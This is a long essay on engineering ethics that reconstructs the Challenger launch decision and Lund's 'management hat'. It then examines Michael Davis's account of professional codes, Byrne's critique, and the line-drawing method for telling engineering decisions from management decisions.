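# Engineering judgment and management judgment in safety-critical decisions

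## What happened on the night before the Challenger launch?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold weather expected the next morning. Lund was vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's solid rocket motors. His superior, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the company's Utah operations, then told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Soon afterward, Lund joined Mason and two other executives in recommending the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

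People who write about engineering ethics still use the remark as shorthand for a dispute about who should make decisions that could kill someone. Some say engineers should, because they know how the machine might fail, while others say managers should, because they answer for the whole organization and have to weigh a technical worry against everything else. Mason could ask Lund to change hats because Lund was both an engineer and an executive.

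Organizations hire engineers to design and test things and say what they will withstand, and managers to run the enterprise. An engineering judgment is a decision or recommendation based on engineering knowledge and the standards of the profession, including the priority it gives to safety. A management judgment weighs the organization's interests, such as cost, schedule, customers and staff. One person may have to make both. Allan McDonald, who directed the shuttle motor project at Thiokol, had degrees in chemical engineering and engineering administration, and he was responsible for the motors' cost and schedule as well as for whether they worked.

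A decision is safety-critical if a mistake in it could kill or injure people. Engineers' codes of ethics contain a rule for such decisions, the safety-paramount rule, which requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. "Paramount" means that this duty outranks loyalty to an employer or a client. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers in the United States, puts the duty first in its code.

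Most of the evidence about the evening comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, which questioned the participants under oath within a month of the accident. None of the seven Thiokol men who testified on 25 February mentioned the safety-paramount rule, though Lund came close when he explained his original advice by saying that the shuttle had people on it. NASA did not record the teleconference, as its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, told the commission. Thiokol also muted its line for the most important half hour, so accounts of the hat remark and the rest of that discussion depend on the memories of the people in the room in Utah.

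### The joint

Each shuttle took off with the help of two solid rocket boosters. Thiokol made the boosters' motors in segments and shipped them to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked them. At each of these "field joints", a rim on one segment (the tang) slotted into a groove on its neighbor (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to stop hot gas from escaping. The primary O-ring lay nearer the gas, with the secondary O-ring behind it as a backup.

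The primary ring had to move before it could seal. The preflight leak test pushed it to the wrong side of its groove, so at ignition the pressure inside the motor had to push it back twenty or thirty thousandths of an inch and wedge it into the gap between the metal parts. But the same pressure also bent the metal and widened the gap, so the ring had very little time to seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, had estimated that if the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the secondary ring would very probably hold. He thought it was less likely to hold between 170 and 330 milliseconds, with possibly no backup after 330 milliseconds.

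Cold made the primary ring slower to seal because it thickened the grease in the groove and made the rubber shrink and harden. Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Cold rubber also springs back poorly, which mattered for both rings once the gap began to widen. Thiokol's laboratory had tested this by squeezing short pieces of O-ring between metal plates and then drawing the plates apart, somewhat more slowly than the real joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes.

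NASA listed the primary O-ring as "Criticality 1", its label for a part whose failure alone would destroy the vehicle. Until December 1982 the label had been "1R", with the R standing for "redundant". NASA dropped the R because the secondary ring could stop sealing when the joint flexed, if the parts had the least favorable dimensions the drawings allowed. From then on, NASA's official position was that nobody should rely on the secondary ring as a backup.

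Most of the evidence about temperature came from two earlier flights. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at about 53°F, the coldest launch up to that time. Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters and found that hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints, leaving coal-black grease across 80 degrees of the circumference in one and 110 degrees in the other. Gas also got past a primary ring on a flight in October 1985, when the temperature was 75°F. The engineer who saw that joint described lighter, greyish soot over an arc of about 40 degrees. Boisjoly took the difference as a sign that cold made blow-by worse, though others could reply that it also happened in warm weather.

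In July 1985 Boisjoly had written to Lund that if a field joint failed in the way a nozzle joint had just done, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". In August his colleague Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, recommended in a memo that flights stop until Thiokol could double the squeeze on the rings. He received no formal answer. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seal, but the flights continued, and both the company and NASA came to treat the joint as what the Rogers Commission called "an acceptable flight risk".

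### The evening of 27 January

NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds at 12:36 p.m. on January 27 and began preparing to launch at 9:38 the next morning. (All times are Eastern.) Forecasters expected the temperature to fall as low as 18°F overnight. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol had any concerns about the cold. By 2:30 p.m., Robert Ebeling, a manager at the Utah plant, had gathered a group of engineers, who had many concerns.

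Ebeling called McDonald, a program manager who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald told him to involve Lund and to come back with a recommended launch temperature and the reasons for it. He said this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". Mason used the same distinction some hours later.

A short first teleconference took place at 5:45 p.m. It left Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, thinking that Thiokol wanted a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. They agreed to talk again once everyone had the data on paper.

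The second teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and connected around thirty people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a couple of hours, and many were handwritten. Boisjoly explained the timing problem. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not; he knew only that colder was worse, and he had been trying since October to get better data. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or above, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. By this time Thiokol expected them to be at about 29°F at launch.

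Mulloy, who managed the booster project for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for space booster programs, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Reinartz then turned to George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering. Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation ("somewhat appalled", by his own account) but would not recommend launching over the company's objection. In practice, this gave Thiokol the power to stop the launch, and Mason later agreed that he had understood this at the time.

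Mulloy then argued that the data did not connect temperature with damage to the rings, and that nothing in them undermined the reasoning used to justify shuttle flights since 1982. He also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. His question about whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April became famous. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he might have used words like those, but he believed that only the people with him at Kennedy had heard them. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer in Utah, had testified the day before that he remembered a comment about April. The newspapers had already printed the line by then, so their coverage may have influenced his memory.

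At around 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Before the Utah group went on mute, McDonald said from Kennedy that cold affected the primary O-ring more than the secondary, which the leak check had already pushed into its sealing position. He said Thiokol should take this into account. He testified that he had not meant this as support for a launch, but Hardy took it that way, and Boisjoly admitted that he too was briefly confused.

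McDonald, who was at Kennedy, kept arguing while the line was silent. He understood that Thiokol had tested and approved the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then about 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd because the propellant was so massive that hours of bitter cold would hardly change its average temperature, however cold the rubber on the outside became.

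The discussion in Utah was meant to take five minutes but lasted thirty. About ten engineers were in the room with four executives. Mason ran the whole Utah operation, Calvin Wiggins ran its space division, and Kilminster worked under Wiggins as head of the booster program. Lund ran engineering for all of Mason's divisions and was the only one of the four whose job was to speak for the engineers.

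According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson got up, walked to the executives' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly laid out photographs of the soot from the two flights. Each stopped when he decided he was not getting through.

The executives had meanwhile found a technical argument for going ahead. In earlier tests, Thiokol had cut pieces out of O-rings and found that a ring could lose an eighth of an inch and still seal. That was roughly three times the erosion on the cold flight of January 1985. They reasoned that if the cold delayed the primary ring, hot gas might erode it more than before, but it would probably still seal. If it did not, the secondary ring was already in place. Kilminster conceded to the Commission that this was the only new point to come out of the caucus, and that Thiokol had already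 had the data before then.

The argument had two serious problems. Boisjoly accepted that the margin for erosion was real but said it did not address his concern, which was how long a stiff ring could take to seat before the gas destroyed it. Sally Ride, the astronaut who sat on the Commission, told Mason that once NASA had classed the joint as Criticality 1, he should not have counted on the secondary ring. Mason replied that he could not comment on the rules, only on what he and his colleagues knew about how the joint behaved in its first fraction of a second.

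Mason then polled the other three executives. Boisjoly remembered Mason turning to Lund at this point and telling him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund voted with the others.

Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m., and Kilminster read out the reasons for launching from a notepad. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at Kennedy, expected to have to sign it, but he refused. Kilminster signed it in Utah instead and faxed it at 11:45 p.m. It stated that the temperature data were "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blow-by" and recommended launch.

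McDonald tried once more to stop the launch, telling Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel it because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the heavy seas where the boosters would come down. He added that he would not want to explain the decision to launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and told him about the seas but not about the argument with Thiokol, which he considered settled and a matter for his own level of management. Aldrich, the associate administrator Jesse Moore and the launch director Gene Thomas had the final say, and none of them knew that Thiokol had objected. Thomas testified that they would not have launched below 53°F if they had known.

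*Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced its loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand motor, where the seals had failed and let hot gas through.

### What the witnesses said

Alton Keel, the executive director of the Commission, asked Mason about the hat remark on 25 February. Mason did not deny it. He said that Thiokol lacked the data to calculate how long the primary ring would take to move, and that "it was going to take a judgment, rather than a precise engineering calculation". On this account, the remark was about deciding under uncertainty, not pleasing a customer. Mason said that nobody in the caucus had discussed the schedule. When Rogers asked whether the remark had put pressure on a subordinate to change his mind, Mason answered, "Well, I hope not, but it could be interpreted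 that way."

Lund gave a different kind of explanation. Thiokol was used to defending its claim to NASA that the motors were ready to fly. That evening, he said, the roles switched, and he found himself looking for a way to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He did not notice the change until several days later. He was describing a shift in the burden of proof, from those who wanted to proceed having to show that it was safe to those who objected having to show that it was unsafe.

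Lund also had technical reasons that deserve some credit. Ten motors had flown at temperatures between 53°F and 75°F without any blow-by, so the problem had appeared at both ends of the range but not in the middle. He could not tell whether temperature was the cause. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told him that he was misreading the record. Chance partly determined whether a given joint leaked, so a run of clean flights did not show that cold was harmless. Where data were lacking, Lund should have listened to his engineers' reasons for expecting cold to matter.

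Feynman's questioning of Boisjoly also showed why nobody could have met the standard of proof that Lund described. The two boosters had six field joints between them, and five held. An engineer who predicted on the 27th that the joints would fail would have been wrong about those five. He could have said at most that the cold had raised the chance of failure too far, and nobody quantified that chance that night.

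McDonald, Boisjoly and Russell also said, independently of Lund, that they had felt the burden of proof shift. Kilminster said he had not. He thought NASA had asked Thiokol to look at its data again, and he felt no great pressure to change his mind. Mason admitted to some pressure but described it as the ordinary kind that came with every review. Of the four who described a shift, Lund had the least to gain from saying so, because it meant admitting that he had missed something he should have seen.

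The accounts conflict most sharply over what the engineers wanted. Mason told Rogers that the engineers were not unanimous. When pressed for names, he said he had thought two of them, Jack Kapp and a colleague called Macbeth, favored launching. Boisjoly said that "there was never one positive, pro-launch statement ever made by anybody" outside the executive group. Both claims can be true, since Mason admitted that no engineer had announced a change of mind and that he was judging how people felt from knowing them. He had polled only the executives, and he took the quieter engineers' silence as consent.

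Russell's testimony shows how little anyone could infer from his silence. Mason had judged him neutral, if anything. Russell said that he had agreed with the 53°F limit and had kept quiet because Boisjoly and Thompson were making the case as well as he could have. He expected Mason to ask for his vote and remembered wondering whether he would have the courage to say no. But he also said that he had seen launching as a higher risk that he did not like, not as a grave danger.

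The Rogers Commission largely sided with Boisjoly. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The testimony strongly supports the finding about the engineers' views, but there is less support for the finding about motive, because no witness described a conversation about the customer during the caucus, and Mason, Lund and Kilminster all gave other reasons. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later challenged the picture of managers on one side and engineers on the other.

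Boisjoly's notes add some weight to his version because he wrote them that evening, after the meeting, whereas Mason reconstructed his chronology after the accident by talking to the participants. Boisjoly's later retelling needs more caution because it includes two details that are absent from his testimony of 25 February. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, a first-person account of the caucus, Mason asks in a low voice whether he is the only one who wants to fly, and he gives the two engineers cold stares.

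Mason and the two engineers, Boisjoly and Thompson, agreed about the state of the evidence. Ride asked the engineers whether they had had data or analysis to show how the joint would perform at 30°F, and both said no. Mason had told her much the same that morning. He concluded that someone had to make a judgment, and he thought the margin for erosion made launching reasonable. The engineers concluded that Thiokol should stay at temperatures where it had some experience. When General Donald Kutyna asked Mason why he could not have waited a day, Mason said that another day would have brought no more information. Kutyna pointed out that it would have brought warmer weather, and Mason agreed.

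When a panel member asked McDonald what kind of decision the final one had been, he called it a management decision. Boisjoly called it that too, and said he left the room that night feeling badly defeated. Yet he also told the Commission that managers have a right to take an engineer's advice and then make up their own minds. He had seen this happen at other companies and did not object to it in principle. Once he had given his view, he did not think there was anything more for him to do.

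## Why does Michael Davis say an engineer should not decide as a manager?

Michael Davis, a philosopher who taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology, thinks Lund was not free to decide as an ordinary manager would, whatever Mason asked of him, because Lund was an engineer and held his post partly for that reason. Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves, but Davis thinks this does not excuse Lund.

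Davis came to the subject from legal ethics. In 1986 he took over an unfinished teaching module on engineers' codes and rebuilt it around the *Challenger* launch. Davis (2024), in *Learning to Teach Engineering Ethics*, recalls that the publisher then lost interest, so he turned the first half into an article called "Thinking Like an Engineer". *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published it in 1991, and it soon became common reading in ethics courses. The module is *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992). Davis expanded the argument in a book also titled *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998).

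Davis also had a practical worry. In the fall of 1986 he taught a class on the launch, using a paper by Richard DeGeorge, a philosopher who worked on business ethics. DeGeorge argued that engineers should do what their managers told them, and that managers told them too little for them to notice most ethical problems anyway. The class troubled Davis because, if DeGeorge was right, an engineer in Lund's position could only obey or lose his job, and an ethics course might not help him.

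### What Mason was asking for

One explanation of the hat remark is that managers learn to handle people and engineers learn to handle things. On this reading, Mason wanted Lund to concentrate on handling his boss, his customer and his staff, and to use his engineering knowledge only to follow what his engineers were saying. Luegenbiehl and Davis find this implausible, because Mason was an engineer too and had just reviewed the evidence himself. The testimony supports them, since the executives argued for launching on technical grounds.

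If Mason was not asking Lund to forget his engineering, then thinking like an engineer must involve more than using technical knowledge. Davis looks for what else it involves in codes of ethics, where engineers have tried for about a century to write down what they expect of one another. His entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Engineering and ethics* (1998), compares these standards to a country's laws, which apply to the people within its jurisdiction. Engineering ethics similarly applies to engineers because they are engineers, whereas ordinary morality applies to everyone.

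These codes have not always put safety first. Under the 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, an engineer's first professional obligation was to protect the interests of the client or employer, and his duties to the public were mostly to inform it. An engineer who followed that code might have found Mason's request reasonable. Davis relies on the later code of the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology (ABET), which contains the safety-paramount rule. Because codes have differed on this point, he has to defend what the ABET code requires and cannot just tell engineers to obey their profession's code.

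### An agreement among engineers

The common explanation that would-be professions adopt codes to copy the most respected ones, especially law and medicine, has several problems. The American Bar Association adopted a code in 1908, four years before the electrical engineers, who certainly knew about it. But Davis points out that engineers did not copy the lawyers' licensing requirement or means of enforcement, and that some early American engineering codes followed a British engineering model. In England, the relatively low-status apothecaries and solicitors adopted codes before the physicians and barristers did. Imitation also doesn't explain why engineers have argued for so long over what their codes should contain.

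Another answer is that a code is a bargain with society, in which members of a profession accept restraints in return for income, prestige and trust. Davis thinks this is better but still inadequate. The early codes had many rules about how engineers should treat each other, including one against supplanting a colleague. The public had no reason to want such rules and might even have preferred that engineers compete.

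Davis defines a profession as a group of people who cooperate to serve a shared ideal better than they could separately. For engineers, the ideal is roughly the efficient design, construction and maintenance of safe and useful things. The code is an agreement among them about how to pursue it. It protects an engineer who resists pressure to cut corners, because she can expect most other engineers not to take advantage of her by doing what she refused to do. Society may reward the group with licenses or other privileges, but the group is already a profession without them.

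In Davis's view, Lund had obligations to other engineers as well as to the astronauts. If putting safety first is part of being an engineer, his staff had a right to expect his support. Davis thinks Lund should have told Mason that a company that wanted a vice president who thought like a manager should not have hired an engineer.

Many people reach the same verdict without Davis's theory. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* reprints his account of the night but explains professions by first asking why the public has to trust doctors and lawyers. It concludes that Lund let the company's needs control his judgment and put the company's interests above the astronauts' welfare. Davis's objections do not rule out this approach, since engineers could have imitated lawyers and sought public trust while also making an agreement among themselves. But Davis can explain why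 an engineer who gives in is being unfair to other engineers.

### Why Lund should have obeyed

Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine Mason replying that Thiokol hired an engineer with common sense, and that safety matters a lot but so do other things. He adds that both men's jobs are at stake and that NASA will look for a more agreeable supplier if they block the launch. Lund then needs a reason to follow the code that does more than repeat that he is an engineer.

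An engineer cannot justify following his profession's code by saying that he promised to, because he may never have made that promise. Perhaps half of American engineers belong to no society with a code, and nobody thinks this exempts them from following their profession's code. Nor can he say that society requires him to follow it. No law binds all engineers to their profession's code, and the public knows too little about engineering ethics to have a view. In any case, both law and public opinion once supported slavery, so neither can determine what is right.

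Davis asks the reader to imagine engineers who obey the law and ordinary morality but do not generally put public safety first. Most working days would be the same as now, but occasionally an employer would want something legal and profitable that put other people at risk. An engineer could object only as a private person, and the employer could replace her with someone who did not mind. Her scruples would seem a defect, like a tendency to make errors. But if engineers in general refused such work, the employer would gain little by replacing her, and she could object as an engineer.

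In an endnote, Davis identifies this as a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a conflict between individual and shared interests. Each person does better by breaking a common rule, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all break it than if all keep it. This explains why engineers would want the rule. The rule alone cannot remove the incentive to break it, however, because an engineer whose colleagues all keep it may still gain by breaking it once.

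Davis gives two reasons against deciding as a manager. First, Lund could justify it only by appealing to Thiokol's welfare or his own, and he could not let other engineers use the same excuse, because a code with that exception would protect nobody. Second, he would be cheating, because he had accepted the benefits of being an engineer by claiming to be one, and fairness required him to follow the rule that made those benefits possible.

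Philosophers have disputed this principle of fairness since Robert Nozick attacked it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the attacks concern benefits that people did not ask for. Davis avoids these by applying the principle only to benefits that people claim voluntarily, as engineers do by choosing their profession. He admits that a profession may not always be worth the trouble of maintaining, and that he has not shown that every engineer gains overall. He infers from people's willingness to be engineers that they generally prefer the arrangement. That inference is weaker for someone like Lund, for whom leaving the profession in mid-career would have been expensive.

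The argument also depends on engineers keeping the rule. Davis accepts that if they did not, the code would have no practical force and Lund would have had no professional reason to follow it. As evidence that they do, he says that Lund's engineers advised against the launch because they put safety first. This evidence is weak, because ordinary concern for seven lives could have led them to give the same advice. Hardy's statement that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection is better evidence, because it shows that a customer who badly wanted to proceed was still prepared to accept a contractor's refusal. Davis and his colleague Vivian Weil also surveyed nearly a hundred former students of her engineering ethics course, though Davis admits that Weil later lost the results. Almost 90% replied, and a few described arguments from the course that had changed a manager's mind.

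### Were the astronauts part of the public?

The ABET code requires engineers to protect "the public", and Lund could have wondered whether this included astronauts, who worked for his client. Luegenbiehl and Davis try to work out what rational engineers would want the term to mean. It cannot mean everyone at once, because a danger to children alone would then not count. It also cannot mean anyone at all, because engineers could then never put a single person in danger, and there would be no airplanes, mountain tunnels or chemical plants.

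Davis defines the public as people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to judge the risk for themselves. One person can therefore belong to the public with respect to one danger but not another. Davis says the Challenger astronauts knew about the ice on the boosters and could have refused to fly, but they did not know about the O-rings. Being paid to take risks does not change this, because people cannot bargain over a risk they don't know about.

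Lund therefore had two acceptable choices. He could refuse to approve the launch, or he could insist that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that Mason might have been very happy with a briefing. Judging by the launch director's testimony, a briefing might well have stopped the launch.

In this argument, Davis condemns Lund for weighing his own, his employer's and his client's interests against the astronauts' safety, but no witness described him doing that. Mason said the executives had judged the motor likely to work, and an engineer who sincerely believed this could have claimed to be holding safety paramount. Davis says in a note that he does not suppose Lund would have explained himself in terms of interests. Elsewhere in the book, he also argues that Lund should have delayed the launch because the engineers could not say it would be safe.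 That argument puts the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, and it applies even if nobody in the room was thinking about the contract.

### How a decent person decides wrongly

Davis had also wondered why people like Lund do such things. In "Explaining Wrongdoing", a 1989 article he reprinted in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, he observes that well-educated wrongdoers often have remarkably little to say about their motives. One of his examples is an engineer at General Electric who moved into sales at 32, after nine years with the company. His superior took him to a meeting where competitors fixed prices, and later let him go alone. Afterward, the man could say only that he had probably been impressed and naive.

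Davis considers the usual explanations for Lund's decision and finds that none fits. Lund had his engineers' training and all their information, and he took too long over the decision to have been careless. Refusing might have lost him his position, but self-interest still favored it, because approving risked his career on a launch his best advisers opposed. Weakness of will means giving in against one's better judgment, but Mason's remark seemed to appeal to Lund's better judgment. Davis takes self-deception more seriously but rejects it because it requires a person to avoid the truth deliberately, and he thinks something more ordinary would explain the facts equally well.

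Davis calls this ordinary process "microscopic vision". A person looking into a microscope sees small things in great detail and misses everything else in the room. Every skill works a little like this. A shoemaker can tell at a glance how well someone's shoes are made, but may not hear what that person is saying. The narrowing is useful, and the person can see what others see just by looking up. Tunnel vision also narrows what a person sees, but without any gain in detail.

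Engineers and managers learn to look at different things, and Davis thinks this matters most when they deal with risk. Engineers proceed only after reducing a risk to a level they consider permissible, often taken from published tables. Where they have no tables, they try not to go far beyond what experience has shown to be safe. Thiokol's original advice to stay at or above 53°F closely fits this approach. Managers weigh a risk against the benefits of taking it, and they count the possible loss of a contract, which engineers would normally leave out.

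Neither engineers' nor managers' habits are better in general. Davis says each group's habits generally suit its own kind of decision, but he admits that this is almost true by definition, so it gives no test for telling the two kinds apart. He argues instead from Lund's job, which was to represent engineering judgment among managers. When Lund took off his engineering hat, he became one more manager and left nobody to do the work the company needed him for, so he failed even by management's standards.

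The argument from Lund's job is narrower than the argument from the code and requires fewer assumptions. A company could make the same complaint about a safety officer who had never studied engineering. The code applies more widely, because Luegenbiehl and Davis apply professional ethics whenever someone uses engineering knowledge or a power he has partly because he is an engineer. By that test, the code also bound Mason when he re-examined the evidence, although Davis directs nearly all his criticism at Lund.

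Microscopic vision explains how Lund could have missed what was special about his job. Companies treat a move into management as a promotion, and engineers get used to deferring to managers, who supposedly take more into account. Thiokol also ran management courses, which Boisjoly mocked as "charm schools". Davis thinks Mason could hardly have made his remark in front of other executives if they had all understood that Lund had a duty to keep his engineering hat on.

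Lund's testimony partly supports this account. Davis reports him as saying that he had "no choice" given what NASA wanted, but Lund told the Rogers Commission more specifically that the burden of proof had shifted and that he had not noticed at the time. Someone with microscopic vision might well say this. But Lund was describing a technical question that had been reversed. He may have been thinking about O-rings the whole time and never weighed risk against benefit as Davis's manager does. Davis offers microscopic vision only as a hypothesis about the price fixer and another of his examples, an insider trader, and it should be treated as a hypothesis about Lund too.

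Davis recommends that organizations keep talking about what they want people to notice. If Thiokol's headquarters had regularly told Lund that it was counting on him to stand up for engineering, Mason might not have made the remark, and could have told NASA that he had no choice. Davis still does not excuse Lund, because he regards moral blindness as a character flaw even when a person's surroundings have produced it.

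### Byrne's objections

In a review for *Teaching Philosophy*, the philosopher Edmund Byrne (2000) found a basic flaw in the book. Davis treats a code of ethics as essential to a profession, yet he also says that engineering societies generally do not enforce their codes. Byrne thought Davis gave as much attention to the codes' failure as to their importance.

Luegenbiehl and Davis describe codes as moral rules that guide an engineer's conscience and other people's judgment of her. An engineer who breaks one will probably keep her membership, and most American engineers have no license to lose, so the main penalty is the bad opinion of those who know what she did. Davis also does not think engineers need to have read the code. He found that many had never seen a copy but still treated safety differently from the way managers did, as if the code were "hard-wired" into them. On this view, the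 code describes a habit that engineers already share, and it can matter even without a tribunal to enforce it.

Byrne's objection is harder to answer when it concerns the protection a code is supposed to give. An engineer can refuse dangerous work with some confidence only if she expects others to refuse it too. On the night before the launch, two engineers argued their case while others who shared their concerns kept quiet, and then their own vice president gave way. Nobody had to fear expulsion from a professional society for keeping quiet or giving way. Davis partly recognizes the problem. He says engineers have good reason to criticize, ostracize or otherwise call to account colleagues who break the code, although he does not think the code strictly obliges them to.

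Byrne also complained that Davis never considers whether engineers have moral responsibilities that don't come from a code. His example is Davis's view that engineers should not take the blame for the social effects of labor-saving devices. Davis says engineers can only guess at these effects, and he leaves society to deal with them through politics. Byrne thinks this cuts engineers off from the society in which they work.

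The complaint overstates Davis's position. Davis writes that engineers are moral agents with responsibilities beyond their profession, and that they cannot escape blame by showing that their profession required them to act as they did. He argues that engineers should obey their code because ordinary morality forbids cheating, and his argument covers only morally permissible conventions. He does deny that engineers have special professional obligations unless a convention creates them.

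Davis says very little about what ordinary morality would have required of Lund. He suggests that it allows people to weigh their own interests against other people's safety, as parents do when they drive a child to school and slightly raise the chance of a fatal accident. The comparison is poor because the added risk from one car is tiny and other drivers know that roads are dangerous. Lund helped to impose a much larger risk on seven people who had not heard of it, and most people would think that wrong even for someone who had never seen a code of ethics. Byrne is right that Lund had this duty whether or not his profession had written it down. The profession's rule gave him a way to act on it, because he could have refused Mason as an engineer doing his job, without defending a personal scruple.

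## How can one tell an engineering decision from a management decision?

Davis gives engineers a reason to put safety first, but no test for telling which decisions are theirs. Harris, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) propose one in *Engineering Ethics*, a textbook for engineering students.

Like Davis, they start by observing that engineers tend to insist on minimum standards of safety and quality before considering anything else, whereas managers balance all considerations against each other.

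A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make, or that engineering standards should at least govern. It either requires engineering expertise or falls under the ethical standards in engineers' codes, especially the duty to protect public health and safety. A proper management decision is one that managers should make, or that management considerations should at least govern. It must concern the organization's well-being, including cost, scheduling, marketing and staff morale or welfare, and it must not force engineers or other professionals to make unacceptable compromises with their technical or ethical standards.

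An engineering decision has to meet only one of its two conditions, because "or" joins them, but a management decision has to meet both. Suppose a factory could save a million dollars by skipping a pressure test on a boiler, but skipping it might kill someone. The danger alone makes this an engineering decision. It would not be a management decision however large the saving, because an engineer would have to approve a boiler she thought unsafe.

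Harris and colleagues say that the distinction depends on which standards should prevail in a decision, so job titles can't settle it. This matters for people like Lund and Mason, who were both engineers and managers. A manager can make a proper engineering decision if she makes it as an engineer should. Engineers should give advice even on management decisions, since they may know which product will be hard to repair in five years.

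### Two valves

For mixed cases, Harris and colleagues use a method they call line drawing. They describe two clear cases, one that almost anyone would call an engineering decision and one that almost anyone would call a management decision. They then list the features that distinguish them: the need for technical expertise and the importance of safety, cost, scheduling and marketing. They draw a line for each feature, with a clear case at either end, and mark where the disputed case falls. Finally, they judge the whole pattern. Counting the marks would be a mistake because one mark for safety may outweigh three for cost, scheduling and marketing.

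In one example of a clear engineering decision, an engineer named Jane Johnson has to choose a valve for a chemical plant she is helping to design for her own firm. A friend of her manager sells Valve B, which does not meet the minimum specification and has already caused several fatal disasters. Valve A costs 5% more, which the firm can easily afford, but it shuts off faster and is much less likely to malfunction in an emergency.

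Harris and colleagues then change the facts so that the valves are equally good and equally safe. Valve B now costs 15% less and arrives much sooner, and its maker might become a customer of Jane's firm. The maker of valve A might become an even bigger customer, but only after a long and expensive effort to win it over. Managers should choose, because they know what each customer is worth and neither choice would compromise an engineer's standards.

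In the disputed version, valve A has a slightly better record of long-term reliability, which makes it somewhat safer. Valve B is 10% cheaper and available sooner. Harris and colleagues think reasonable people could disagree about who should make this choice.

These versions differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to see which difference matters most. In a simpler version, the specification allows a valve to fail once in every 1,000 attempts to close it, and both valves fail only once in 10,000. Valve B costs 10% less and arrives six weeks earlier. Managers should make this choice, and they will probably choose B.

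Now suppose valve A fails only once in 12,000 attempts, and nothing else changes. Jane would have a reason to prefer A, but B is still ten times better than the specification requires, so buying it would be an acceptable compromise. If B instead fails once in 1,500 attempts, it still passes but fails eight times as often as A, and the choice becomes hard to classify. If B fails once in 500, the decision becomes an engineering one, because Jane would have to approve a part that breaks the standard for the job, even though the price and delivery date haven't changed. Halving B's price would not make it a management decision again, because engineers apply the minimum standard before they look at the price. Managers could still decide that the plant was no longer worth building.

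Whether a decision belongs to engineers or managers can also depend on what a failure would do, even when the failure rate is the same. If the valve that fails once in 1,500 attempts controls the water for washing the floors, a failure leaves a puddle, and managers can buy whichever valve they like. If it holds back a poisonous gas, engineers have a strong claim to the decision, and they might also say that the specification is too lax.

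Line drawing is a version of casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from clear cases to doubtful ones. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, traces its recent revival to a commission on medical research that the US Congress set up in 1974. The members' religious and philosophical differences stalled the commission until they discussed particular experiments they all found objectionable. They could then agree on what had made those experiments wrong.

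Engineers may have fewer such cases to start from, since Harris thought that they had discussed benchmark cases less than doctors had. He also calls the method conservative, because it assumes that people's existing judgments about the clear cases are right, and those judgments may be wrong when a technology is new. Someone also still has to decide how much each feature counts, so the method is not an algorithm. Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, object that it focuses on single acts by individuals and leaves out the workplace routines that lead up to them.

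The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck thinks that approaches of this kind are too rationalistic. In her view, a moral problem is more like a design problem than a multiple-choice question, and the engineer looks for a solution that meets several demands at once. In one of her examples, there is money to improve only one of two intersections, a rural one with a few fatal crashes or an urban one with many minor crashes. Whitbeck suggests cheaper signs at both. In *The Moral Designer*, a review of her book, van Amerongen (2004) replies that this bypasses the question of how to weigh minor accidents against deaths, which someone may still need to answer.

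Both are right that Jane should look for a third valve before she argues with her manager about the first two. Harris and colleagues themselves recommend looking for a "creative middle way" between conflicting duties. Waiting for warmer weather, as General Kutyna suggested to Mason, would have been such a solution. But Thiokol's executives did not take it, so somebody had to decide whether the motor could fly in the cold.

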